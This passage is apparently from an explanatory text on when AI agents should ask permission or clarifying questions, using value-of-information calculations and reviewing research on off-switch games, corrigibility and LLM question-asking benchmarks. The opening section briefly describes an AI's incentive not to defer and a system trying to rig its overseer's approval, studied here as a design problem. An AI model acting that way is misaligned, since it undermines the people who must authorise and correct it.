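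The main argument for requiring authorization regardless of its computed value is that the computation relies on the beliefs the person is supposed to check. Suppose a good act is worth 10 points, a bad one is worth −100, and the robot estimates a 99% chance that the act is good. The person misjudges the act 20% of the time. If the robot's estimate is right, having to wait lowers the average result by about 1.2 points. If the true chance is 60%, acting is worth −34 on average and waiting −3.2, so the requirement saves about 31 points. The requirement is worthwhile if the chance that the robot has made this mistake is above about 4%. The builders have to estimate that chance themselves, since the robot's own estimate of it could be wrong for the same reason as its 99% estimate.

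This doesn't justify asking permission for everything. If a bad act is worth only −10 and the robot is 95% sure the act is good, asking is worthwhile only if the chance that the true figure is 60% is above about 43%. Builders should therefore decide in advance which acts need permission, based mainly on how much harm each act could do and whether anyone could undo it.

Asking permission also works better if the person has the relevant facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that helps delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or new operating system, and the AI knows which version the deletion code is for. Running old code on the new system does little harm, but running new code on the old system crashes it. If the AI always asks permission without explaining, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs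 old code at once and asks only about new code, the average payoff is 1.75, so even an AI that shares the person's goals has a reason not to defer. If it says which version the code is for before it asks, the person can always decide correctly, and the average payoff is 2.

A permission rule has to withstand both errors and attempts by the system to rig the answer. Carey recommends putting shutdown in a small module that programmers can verify separately and that still works if the rest of the system is faulty. The system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks deference and a working off switch above the task reward, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this approach doesn't require the system to be uncertain about preferences. Because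 a system that needs approval may try to influence the answer, builders should also decide in advance how important requests are worded and who receives them.

People can relax the requirement in areas where a system has proved reliable. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) shows that trusting an AI with every decision requires almost perfect agreement on values, but that delegating a limited kind of decision can be sensible without it. For instance, a user could authorize any refundable flight under £200. Within that limit, the assistant can use the value of information to decide whether to ask about price or time. For a more expensive ticket, it needs the user's approval, even if it is 99% sure the user would agree.

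## A language-model agent that computes the value of each question

In the flight example, the assistant took its probabilities and utilities from a table. An assistant built on a language model has no such table, but the model can write questions, predict how people would reply and give a probability for each possibility. Researchers have used these abilities to compute the value of a question asked in ordinary language.

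### Ranking questions on a help forum

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, made an early attempt with small neural networks. Their data consisted of 77,097 posts from three computing sites on Stack Exchange, a group of websites where people post problems and others often ask for missing details before helping. Each post came with a clarifying question and an answer.

In one example, someone wants help with settings on Ubuntu, an operating system. It makes sense to ask which version they have. Asking about their wifi card would not help solve the problem, and asking whether they have one specific version is too narrow, because a "no" rules out only that version.

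Rao and Daumé gave each candidate question q the score

score(q) = Σₐ P(a | post, q) × U(post + a)

where a is a possible answer and U measures how complete the post would be with that answer added. They call this score EVPI, but it values the answer to a single question, so it is closer to EVSI, with two differences. It doesn't consider what a helper would do after each answer, and it doesn't subtract the value of the post as it stands. The missing subtraction doesn't affect the ranking, since it would be the same for every question about a post. But without it, and without a question cost, the score can't show whether any question is worth asking.

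The network learned to give a value near 1 to the question and answer that actually followed a post, and a value near 0 to those taken from nine similar posts. U therefore does not measure how much an answer helped, either.

For 500 posts, pairs of experts chose the best of ten candidate questions. The model's highest-scoring question matched at least one expert's choice for 27.7% of the posts, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary neural network given the same information and 17.5% for random selection. When Rao and Daumé excluded the question someone had actually asked about each post, the neural models no longer differed significantly, so the advantage may have come largely from recognising that question.

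### From a score to a decision

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information: A Framework for Human-Agent Communication*, added acts to choose from, a utility for each act and a penalty for asking a question, all of which the forum score lacked. They used general language models without further training. At each turn, the agent goes through these steps.

1. Ask the model for the probability of each thing the user might want or have, such as each of 15 diseases.
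2. Calculate the expected utility of every act. The highest is the value of acting now.
3. Have the model write a few questions with a limited set of replies, such as yes and no.
4. For each question, have the model predict the reply under each possibility. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each reply.
5. Add each hypothetical reply to the conversation, ask the model for new probabilities, and find the best act again.
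6. Average the resulting values over the replies, then subtract the value of acting now and the question cost.
7. If the best question has a positive result, ask it and start again with the real reply. Otherwise, act.

Step 6 gives the ENBS of a single question, so the rule is myopic. Multiplying all the utilities by ten makes a question worth ten times as much, as in the flight example.

Step 5 can go wrong because the model generates its new probabilities from scratch, so they may not average out to the old ones. Suppose the flight assistant considers asking for the user's favourite colour, and the model raises the probability that the user is price-minded from 0.7 to 0.8 whatever the reply. The expected value of flight A rises from 76 to 84, so the assistant computes a gain of 8 points, more than the 5-point penalty for asking, even though the question can't change the booking. Applying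 Bayes' theorem to the replies predicted in step 4 would prevent this.

### Guessing games, flights and shopping

Dong and colleagues tested the agent with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, on three kinds of task.

- In 20 Questions, the agent identified one of 100 animals for 1 point, or one of 15 diseases for 10 points. The medical cases used real conversations between doctors and patients.
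- In the flight task, it saw which flights a user had chosen in five earlier rounds and had to pick one of three new ones.
- In the shopping task, it received a request with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt", and had to find the product the user wanted.

The researchers compared their method with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to stop, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several fixed numbers and thresholds and used the best-performing ones in the comparison.

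The paper reports that the method matched or beat the best tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. The printed results show a baseline scoring higher in five conditions, three of them by small margins, so "matched" must include narrow losses. The clearest success was the flight task. With GPT-4.1 and a question cost of 0.01, the agent asked 1.5 questions on average and earned as much from its choices as an agent that always asked four. In the shopping task, the method did about as well as the best baseline.

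The next table shows Gemini's results on 20 Questions as the question cost rises.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best baseline | Which baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | 90% confidence |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | 90% confidence |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | 50% confidence |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never ask |

Each figure is a total for ten animal games, worth one point each, and one medical case, worth ten points, so a perfect score would be 20 before deductions for questions. For example, GPT-4.1 with five questions per game identified 24% of the animals and 51% of the diseases. With 0.01 deducted for each of the 55 questions, its total was 10 × 0.24 + 10 × 0.51 − 55 × 0.01 = 6.95.

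Combining the games handicaps the baselines, because each baseline has to use one setting for both. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.05, the value-of-information agent scored 9.07 and the best baseline scored 8.30. An agent that used a 90% confidence threshold for animals and ten questions for diseases would have scored 8.96. The method's advantage is therefore mainly that nobody has to find the right setting for each game.

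With Gemini, the agent also seems to have chosen better questions. It diagnosed 55% of the medical cases correctly with an average of 7.6 questions, while the fixed-number baseline got 30% right with ten.

### Why asking lost points at a high cost

An agent with accurate beliefs should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, since it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. But at a cost of 0.20 per question, the Gemini agent finished 0.96 below zero. It must have asked at least about five questions across the eleven games, and they gained less than they cost. Unless this was chance, the agent overestimated the value of its questions.

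In an example from the paper, the agent valued its first question, whether the animal was a mammal, at 0.26 points, which also seems too high. If 100 animals are equally likely, a yes-or-no question can at best raise the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, which is worth 0.01 points. Allowing the reply "maybe", as the agent did, could raise that value to 0.02. Such overestimates would also explain why the GPT-4.1 agent hardly reacted to the question cost. When the cost rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average number of questions per animal game fell only from 11.8 to 11.5.

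Part of the error may come from the optimizer's curse, and part from the restated probabilities in step 5.

These errors probably helped at low costs. At a cost of 0.05 per question, a myopic agent with accurate beliefs would ask nothing about the animals, because the first question is worth so little by itself. Yet seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish 128 animals, and together they would cost only 0.35. An agent that overestimates the value of each question keeps asking long enough to find the animal. At 0.20 per question, seven questions cost 1.40, which is more than finding the animal is worth, so the same error leads to a loss.

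At that cost, the agent would have done better to ask about diseases and simply guess the animals, which would also have beaten never asking. Halving the list of 15 diseases doubles the chance of a correct diagnosis from about 7% to 13%, which is worth 0.67 points. According to the paper's appendix, Gemini diagnosed 29% of cases correctly after five questions. At 0.20 points per question, that would leave a net 1.9 points, compared with 0.6 for guessing at once. The appendix and the cost table give different figures for Gemini, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

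### Which numbers the researchers supplied

The method needs no tuned threshold, but the researchers had to choose the utilities and the question cost. At a cost of 0.05 per question, twenty questions cost as much as a correct animal guess is worth, and 200 cost as much as a correct diagnosis is worth. Nobody measured whether users would agree with these tradeoffs. The method also assigns every question the same cost, although naming a preferred airline takes less effort than describing a pain. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the cost is a simplification and say that a better measure could replace it without changing the rest of the method.

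The agent also depends on the model to write good questions. The prompts tell the model to write five at a time, and if none of them is useful, the agent acts, even when a better question exists. In the guessing games, the agent received the complete list of animals or diseases, but a real user may want something that isn't on any list.

The probabilities come from the model, so their calibration matters. Dong and colleagues checked how often the model's most likely answer was correct at each level of stated probability. The models were reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diseases, where the stakes were ten times as high. This check covers only the most likely answer, but the value of a question also depends on the probabilities of the alternatives.

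A model that is too sure of a diagnosis may stop asking questions too soon, like the flight assistant with the wrong prior. Poor calibration can also make it ask too many. If it expects a reply to raise its accuracy from 50% to 80%, but the reply would raise it only to 55%, it values the question at 3 points instead of 0.5.

### Confidence thresholds and information gain

A confidence threshold is much simpler to use. The model states its best guess and how sure it is, and the agent asks until that figure is high enough. To see what the right threshold would be, suppose a correct guess is worth r points, a question costs c, and the answer would reveal the truth. The agent should ask if its confidence p is below

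1 − c/r

With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the threshold is 95% for an animal worth 1 point and 99.5% for a disease worth 10. Real questions reveal less, so the right thresholds are lower and depend on which questions are available.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with two conversations. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca. An agent with a 90% threshold made the same guess after 17. In the medical case, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions, when it was 90% sure of a wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information agent still estimated that further questions were worth 0.70 points, so it continued to the thirteenth question and correctly diagnosed constipation.

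An agent can also have low confidence for reasons that asking the user won't fix, such as a task that is too hard for the model. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has the agent rate its confidence in its next action separately from how much the request leaves unspecified.

In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) choose questions by information gain. To guess an animal, their program has the model list 20 animals that fit the answers so far and write five yes-or-no questions. The program then works out the answer to each question for each animal and asks the question that divides the list most evenly. A question that splits the animals ten and ten yields 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single animal from the other 19 yields 0.29 bits.

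This method found the animal sooner than letting the model pick a question directly. It worked better when the program treated all the listed animals as equally likely than when it used the model's own probabilities, which is another reason to be careful with those probabilities. In a programming task where the questions were test cases, the method also improved on the model's first choice of question, though the improvement was smaller for more capable models.

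Kobalczyk and colleagues don't give a rule for when to stop asking questions. They used a fixed number of rounds, ten for the animal tasks and four for the programming tasks. Their formula can subtract a penalty for asking, but the penalty was the same for every question, so it didn't affect which one the agent picked.

### A guaranteed rate of success

A designer who can't quantify how bad mistakes are may still know how many are acceptable. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe KnowNo, a method that lets a robot ask for help often enough to reach a chosen success rate. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

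Suppose the target is 85%. The designers collect 400 example situations and label the right action in each. For every situation, the language model writes four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each option a probability. The designers then look for a cutoff that the right action's probability reaches in 341 of the 400 situations, slightly over 85%. Suppose the cutoff is 0.2. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If only one is left, it acts. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

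If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, the model may give the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.30. Both pass the cutoff, so the robot asks. With 0.80 and 0.10, it would pick up the plastic bowl without asking. (Ren and colleagues make the cutoff a little stricter to allow for an unlucky set of examples.)

This works even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, because a worse model only makes the robot ask more. In kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, the robot using Google's PaLM 2 chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the rate of correct plans in tests without the physical robot was the same, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases.

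The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same distribution as the examples, the person always answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the plan. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes chose correctly but failed to carry out its choice.

KnowNo also counts all mistakes equally. If 90 of 100 requests are about drinks and ten are about what can safely go in a microwave, a robot could get all ten microwave requests wrong and still meet an 85% target. The designers could set a separate, higher target for dangerous requests, but they would need enough labelled examples of those. The method also doesn't account for how disruptive a question would be. A robot with an 85% target asks just as often when its owner is in a meeting as when its owner is idle.

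Recent work extends such guarantees to conversations. *Conf-Gen* (2026) describes a chatbot that keeps asking for clarification until, with a chosen probability, the user's question is no longer ambiguous. The chatbot has to ask more when that probability is set higher. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides the permitted error rate among the turns of a conversation, so a system can stop early on easy questions and still meet its overall target.

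Guarantees are harder to keep when an agent takes many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that earlier decisions change which situations come later, so the examples used for calibration may no longer be representative. To address this, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences of steps and score each sequence by its least certain step. In a sorting task with a target of 75%, the robot planned correctly 76% of the time, but it needed help at some point in 92% of the trials.

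### When the user can correct the result

An assistant may not need to ask first if the user can easily correct what it does. Suppose answers and corrections are always right, and changing a wrong flight booking lowers the user's utility by k points. Booking flight A at once is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (90 − k) = 97 − 0.3k. Asking first is worth 97 − 5 = 92. The assistant should book first if k is below about 17.

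Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into an agent called REVOIR. A language model writes five guesses about what the user means and rates how well each fits the conversation, so the agent doesn't need to be given a list of possibilities. The model also writes five questions and simulates one reply to each question for every guess. When the agent calculates the value of acting at once, it includes the expected benefit of a correction, multiplied by the chance that the user will make one. It estimates that chance as 1 minus the probability of its best guess.

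The researchers tested REVOIR on questions with several possible meanings, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The table gives results for conversations that ended with the agent's answer. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Information gain, largest word allowance | 9.1 | 0.536 |
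| REVOIR, smallest word allowance | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| Reason in words, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, largest word allowance | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Majority vote of 20 such reasoned decisions | 5.6 | 0.564 |

REVOIR reached the same score as information gain with about a fifth of the questions. The majority vote did slightly better than REVOIR but needed much more computation. When users could correct the answers, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total. At its best, information gain scored 0.58 with 6.9 questions and corrections, and REVOIR scored 0.57 with 3.6.

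In a household task with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

REVOIR's penalty for asking questions is a chosen value, like the 0.05 in the guessing games. Messages carry no penalty up to a limit, such as 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user, and the penalty then rises with length. Ten short questions would therefore carry no penalty, though most people would find them annoying. The users were also all simulated. When human annotators judged whether a user would accept an answer, they agreed with the simulation in 72 of 89 cases.

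Longer reasoning was no substitute for calculating the value of a question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions at reasoning settings above "low". The model appeared to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer, not to check whether it had understood the request.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models decide by themselves when to stop asking questions. A model earns 1 point for working out what the user meant, and loses points for unhelpful questions and for the amount of text it writes. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out 84% of requests and GPT-4.1 79%, and both scored about 0.66 with fewer than 1.5 questions on average. K2-Think V2 worked out 74% but scored −4.24, mostly because it wrote so much. A planning program given the possible meanings did considerably better than all of them. Even the best model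 missed an average of 56% of the program's gain over answering at once.

The simulated users in those tests were cooperative. When simulated users gave vague replies instead, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked nearly twice as many questions and its score fell from 0.57 to 0.43. When they contradicted themselves, its score fell to 0.40. Llama 4 Maverick still understood almost as many requests, but it also needed more questions. An agent that assumes clear replies will overestimate the value of its next question to users who don't give them, so its builders should simulate vague and contradictory replies too.

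## New users without a history: trained question-askers and explicit belief models

An assistant that meets a new user has no past choices to learn from, which researchers call the cold-start problem. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, describe two people who ask what to do about a headache. One is a marathon runner who wants fast relief before a race, and ibuprofen would suit them. The other is pregnant and should avoid ibuprofen, but she may not know that, so she may not mention her pregnancy. A request like this can involve 20 to 30 preferences, too many to ask about, and each user cares about only two to four of them.

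An assistant can ask a new user about a few preferences and infer the rest if preferences tend to go together. Suppose it has to make ten choices of style when it explains something, such as whether to include jokes or formal definitions. Half of its earlier users were casual and half were formal, and on each choice 90% of users want what is typical of their type. Without asking anything, the assistant gets five choices right on average. If it asks about jokes, it can be 90% sure of the user's type and guess each of the other nine preferences with 82% accuracy, which raises the average to 8.4. A second question adds less than 0.2, because the assistant has already learned most of what it can about the user's type from the first. If the ten preferences were unrelated, the question about jokes would raise the average only to 5.5.

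### How Pep chooses its questions

Bose and colleagues built a program called Pep that learns such connections from earlier users who have stated all their preferences. The version they tested predicts each preference as a weighted sum of the answers so far. It has around 10,000 parameters, because each field has about 400 possible preferences and each preference has 25 weights. For a new user, Pep works as follows.

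1. Start with the preferences that earlier users had for this kind of task.
2. Calculate how informative a question about each remaining preference would be, and ask the best one.
3. Update the predictions for all the other preferences with Bayes' theorem.
4. After five questions, predict the user's full set of preferences and pass it to a language model, which writes the response.

In step 2, Pep can score questions by information gain about what kind of user this is, so a question scores highly if its answer would help predict many other preferences. A simpler version selects the preference whose prediction is least certain. Bose and colleagues used whichever version did better on a separate dataset.

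They compared Pep with an eight-billion-parameter language model that they had trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. The tests used simulated users with preferences about how an assistant should answer problems in four fields. In the table, a response written without any knowledge of the user's preferences scores 0, and one written with full knowledge of them scores 100.

| | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense | Average |
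|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask good questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Language model trained to ask | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| No questions, average preferences assumed | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Pep | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

Pep averaged 80.8 and the trained model 68.5. Bose and colleagues summarise the saving as 3 to 5 times fewer interactions, but it varied widely by field. The trained model needed about 2.5 times as many questions as Pep to do equally well in mathematics and 7 times as many in medicine. In the other two fields, the trained model did worse with 15 questions than Pep did with one.

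The method in the third row asks nothing and assumes that every user has average preferences, yet it beat the trained model in three of the four fields. Pep's five questions added 5.3 points to that baseline, or about one point per question. Pep always asks a fixed number of questions and has no penalty for asking, so it provides no way to decide whether a one-point gain justifies another question.

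Most of Pep's gain over using average preferences came from its belief model, not its choice of questions. Five questions chosen by Pep closed 24% of the gap between average preferences and full knowledge, while five random questions closed 21%. When Bose and colleagues removed the connections between preferences, asking questions hardly helped.

### Why the trained model repeated itself

When two users gave different answers to the same question, Pep's next question differed 39% to 62% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 0% to 28% for the trained model. In mathematics, the trained model asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers.

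Bose and colleagues blame the reward, a single score the model received for each conversation after the final response. That score didn't show which questions had helped. With 20 preferences to choose from, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five questions. A fixed list of questions about common preferences scores fairly well with most users, so training can settle on one before the model has learned to use the replies. Pep doesn't have this problem because it learns from profiles that record each preference separately.

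In one example, a casual user and a formal user both wanted to know why someone might walk to work. Both methods began by asking about a conversational tone. The trained model then asked both users about academic citations and technical terms, and found at most one of each user's three preferences. Pep then asked the casual user about humour and the formal user about definitions, and found all three preferences for both.

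Changing the questions doesn't help by itself, though. CollabLLM, a model trained for conversation in general, changed its next question more often than Pep in two of the four fields, but scored only 20 to 26 because it asked about generic topics such as the user's background.

### When there are no earlier users either

Pep needs complete profiles from earlier users, which a new service doesn't have. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) get the initial beliefs from a language model instead. They ask it, for example, how many Swiss francs a particular traveller would pay to save an hour, and convert the answer into weights for a choice model. The program then updates the weights as the user makes real choices.

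On seven sets of survey data, this method predicted people's first choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a prior that favoured nothing. Judged by the probabilities it gave to people's choices, it did as well as survey data from about 6 to 40 people, so it mainly helps a service's first users. On most of the datasets, it worked almost as well when the language model was given no information about the individual. The plausible ranges the model gave were also far too narrow. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen them about 16-fold to make them usable, so they set the uncertainty themselves.

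A service can also build its beliefs as it goes along. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes a simulated tutoring system that shows each student two answers in different teaching styles and records which one they choose. The system learns from completed sessions what types of student there are, then works out each new student's type during the session. Students get an answer to their question whichever one they choose, so giving their preference takes little extra effort.

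### Rewarding each question

The best argument for training is that real requests are often unclear in ways nobody has listed. Pep can only choose from a list of preferences written in advance. A trained language model can detect that a sentence has two meanings and write a question about it, without a belief model and without simulating replies while the user waits. The trained model that did poorly in Pep's tests received one reward per conversation, but other researchers have found ways to reward the question itself.

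Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, judge a question by the conversation that follows. The people who rate responses for training usually see only the next message, so a complete answer based on a guess can look better than a question. Suppose five people ask about "football", and three of them mean the American game. A direct answer about the American game satisfies three people. Asking which game they mean and then answering accordingly satisfies all five, so the model learns to ask. A vague question that still leads to the American answer for everyone satisfies only three, and the direct answer is preferred in a tie to discourage pointless questions.

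Their method, which simulates the users' replies, improved the accuracy of three small language models by about 4 to 6 points compared with training on ratings of the next message alone. These models asked a question every time. Versions that could choose whether to ask did so for 56% to 61% of requests and were less accurate. But apart from the tie rule, the training ignores the burden that questions place on users, so it would favour asking even if the question helped only one user in a hundred.

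Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, combine two rewards in a method called CIGAsk. The first is for how useful a question was:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

This reward is counterfactual because it compares the real conversation with one in which the user's reply is missing. A fixed copy of the language model estimates the probability of the correct answer in each case. If the reply raises that probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. When a model asked for "more context", the user only repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. A model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

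The second reward is for asking at the right time. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear request or answers an ambiguous one without asking. It gains nothing extra for answering a clear request directly.

The table shows results for questions about financial reports, all with the same seven-billion-parameter language model. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the final answer matches the correct one.

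| | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Told to decide for itself | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for usefulness | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for timing | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |

When the probabilities came from the model being trained instead of the fixed copy, the score fell to 0.607, probably because the reward kept shifting as the model changed. The method also worked on two other datasets after retraining. On general knowledge questions outside its training data, the model asked for clarification less than 10% of the time.

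These results show that training can teach a model to respond to ambiguity, but the model still asks many unnecessary questions. About 16% of the requests in the financial data are ambiguous, so in 100 requests the model would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. Without the reward for timing, it would ask about only six. Asking about the 30 extra requests raises the average score across all 100 by 0.059, or about 0.2 for each extra request. If a perfect answer is worth 1, the extra questions are worthwhile only if asking them reduces the value to the user by less than 0.2 per request.

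The size of the rewards also sets an implicit penalty for asking. If only the reward for timing is counted, the model earns more reward on average by asking whenever the request has more than a one in three chance of being ambiguous, whether the answer is trivial or important. To change that threshold, the developers have to retrain the model, which took 22 hours on eight high-end processors. An agent that computes the value of each question can use a new penalty immediately.

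The first reward is the same whether the chance of a correct answer rises from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%, although the second improvement is far more valuable to the user. CIGAsk also needs training data in which every request has a known correct answer and is labeled as ambiguous or not. Financial tables can supply these, but for a preference such as tone, the only correct answer is what that user would have liked. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, their simulated user also cooperates and knows exactly what it wants. No experiment has compared CIGAsk with Pep, but training is more promising for unclear requests, while an explicit belief model is more promising for preferences that many users share and can state.

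### How many questions to ask, and who benefits

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, weigh the burden of questions against what an assistant can infer, using a model much like the example with casual and formal users. A user has n preferences, the assistant asks about k of them and guesses the rest, and B of the guesses are wrong. The user's utility is

U = n − k − B

so each question takes away as much as one correct preference adds.

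In the example with ten choices and two equally common types, asking nothing gives an average utility of 5, one question gives 7.4 and two give 6.6. One question is best because the answer nearly identifies the user's type. The answer would reveal less if people followed their type less closely, and one question would no longer be worth asking if they departed from it more than a third of the time.

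The result changes if one type is rare. Suppose 90% of users are casual and 10% are formal. An assistant that asks nothing and always writes casually gives casual users a utility of 9 and formal users a utility of 1, for an average of 8.2. Every question lowers that average. If the assistant asked two questions, casual users would get 7.1 and formal users 6.0, but the average would fall to 7.0. An assistant that maximises the average therefore asks nothing and never finds out which users are formal.

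This is how inference from the majority fails people with unusual preferences. The assistant could identify most of them by asking, but they are too few to justify questioning everyone. More accurate beliefs about the population don't help, since the beliefs in this example are already correct. The assistant could instead mix the two styles, which would give everyone an average of 5 without any questions. Park and colleagues show that this kind of hedging becomes optimal when designers care enough about inequality.

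They also asked how the best number of questions changes as designers give more weight to the worst-off users. In the theoretical model, this number can rise at first but eventually falls to zero. Asking about everything leaves every user with a utility of zero, which is no better than what the unluckiest user would get without questions.

A test on real preferences gave a different result, because questions were less of a burden. Park and colleagues used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and set a penalty of 0.3 per question. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. As they put more weight on the worst-off users, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten, which leaves every user with a utility of 7. Asking fewer than three questions didn't improve the average, so a myopic assistant would probably have asked none.

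Fairness therefore supports asking more only if the burden of answering is small enough. The model also treats this burden as equal for everyone. An assistant could limit it by asking one short question that casual users can skip, or by saving unusual preferences so that people only have to state them once.

### Choosing questions from a million items

Online shops and film services have to choose questions from a much larger set. A catalogue of a million items contains about 500 billion pairs that a recommender system could ask a user to compare. Many systems choose the pair with the highest information gain. In *Gradient-Based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) instead choose questions by their expected value, starting from a prior based on other users.

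To avoid checking every pair, they describe each item by a list of numbers and let the numbers for the two items in the question take any values, including ones no real item has. The computer adjusts these numbers step by step to raise the question's value. It then works out which real item it would recommend after each possible choice, and asks the user to compare those items instead. If users always pick the item they like better, replacing the made-up items with real ones can't lower the question's value. As in Cohn's result for robots, a good question offers a choice between things the system might actually do.

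In simulations with about 1,700 films, the average loss from recommending something other than the user's favourite fell by 90% after six comparisons of two films. With five films at a time, it took three or four questions. A simple shortcut, which picks two possible users at random and asks the real user to compare their favourite films, needed only five comparisons. Checking every pair to find the most valuable question gave the best results for the first two questions but not after that, which Vendrov and colleagues attribute to the method looking only one question ahead. The main advantage of their own method is speed. It took one to three seconds to choose which five books to show out of a million, compared with almost 18 for an older method.

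In *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, Martin, Boutilier and colleagues (2024) train a neural network on records of earlier sessions to predict how a user will reply to each question and how much the user will like the final recommendation. The system uses those predictions to calculate the EVSI of each question, and can look several questions ahead by searching a tree of questions and replies.

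In tests with film and music data, the trained question-asker was usually faster than a method that updates an explicit model of the user, and its recommendations were as good or better. It also doesn't assume that a single point can describe a person's taste, an assumption that fails for someone who likes both horror and musicals. However, the replies were simulated, and the training sessions used random questions. Records from a real service would mostly cover the questions it already tends to ask, so predictions for other questions would be less reliable.

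### Preferences that people have not formed

All these methods assume that users know what they want when asked. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that this is often false. A first-time hiker who wants boots can name a price and a colour, but can't say how deep the treads should be without knowing what difference the depth makes. The paper distinguishes features users can be asked about directly, features they can judge only from examples, and features that need an explanation first.

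In one study, 25 people imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten features. Everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The features they needed help with varied from person to person.

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test in which a language model talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items. The model succeeds if the shopper picks the right item. None of the five models they tested, the newest from early 2026, succeeded more than 56% of the time with clothes, films or books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% after a conversation. The models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but none explained technical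 features. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions of items with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

When a user doesn't understand a feature, a plain question about it has an EVSI of zero, because the reply doesn't depend on what would suit them. Explaining the feature before asking can raise the EVSI considerably, though the user then has more to read. Sometimes an assistant can avoid the explanation by asking about a fact. The woman with the headache may have no view on the safety of ibuprofen, but she can say whether she is pregnant.

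A survey of 810 patients in Canadian family practices shows the same problem with a more serious decision. Howard, Bansback and colleagues (2017), in *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, asked people aged 50 and over to rate how important various things would be to them near the end of life. Ratings for living as long as possible and for comfort had a correlation of 0.08, although the researchers expected people who put more weight on one to put less on the other. The ratings were also only weakly correlated with the treatments people chose (0.03 to 0.13).

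Patients can reasonably want both a long life and comfort, but their ratings of each don't tell a doctor which one to give up. At least half of the patients who rated comfort gave it the maximum of 10, so that question could hardly affect a decision. Howard and colleagues recommend questions that force a trade-off, such as whether someone would accept weeks on a breathing machine for a small chance of recovery. They suggest these questions may also help people work out what they value.

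### When the question changes the answer

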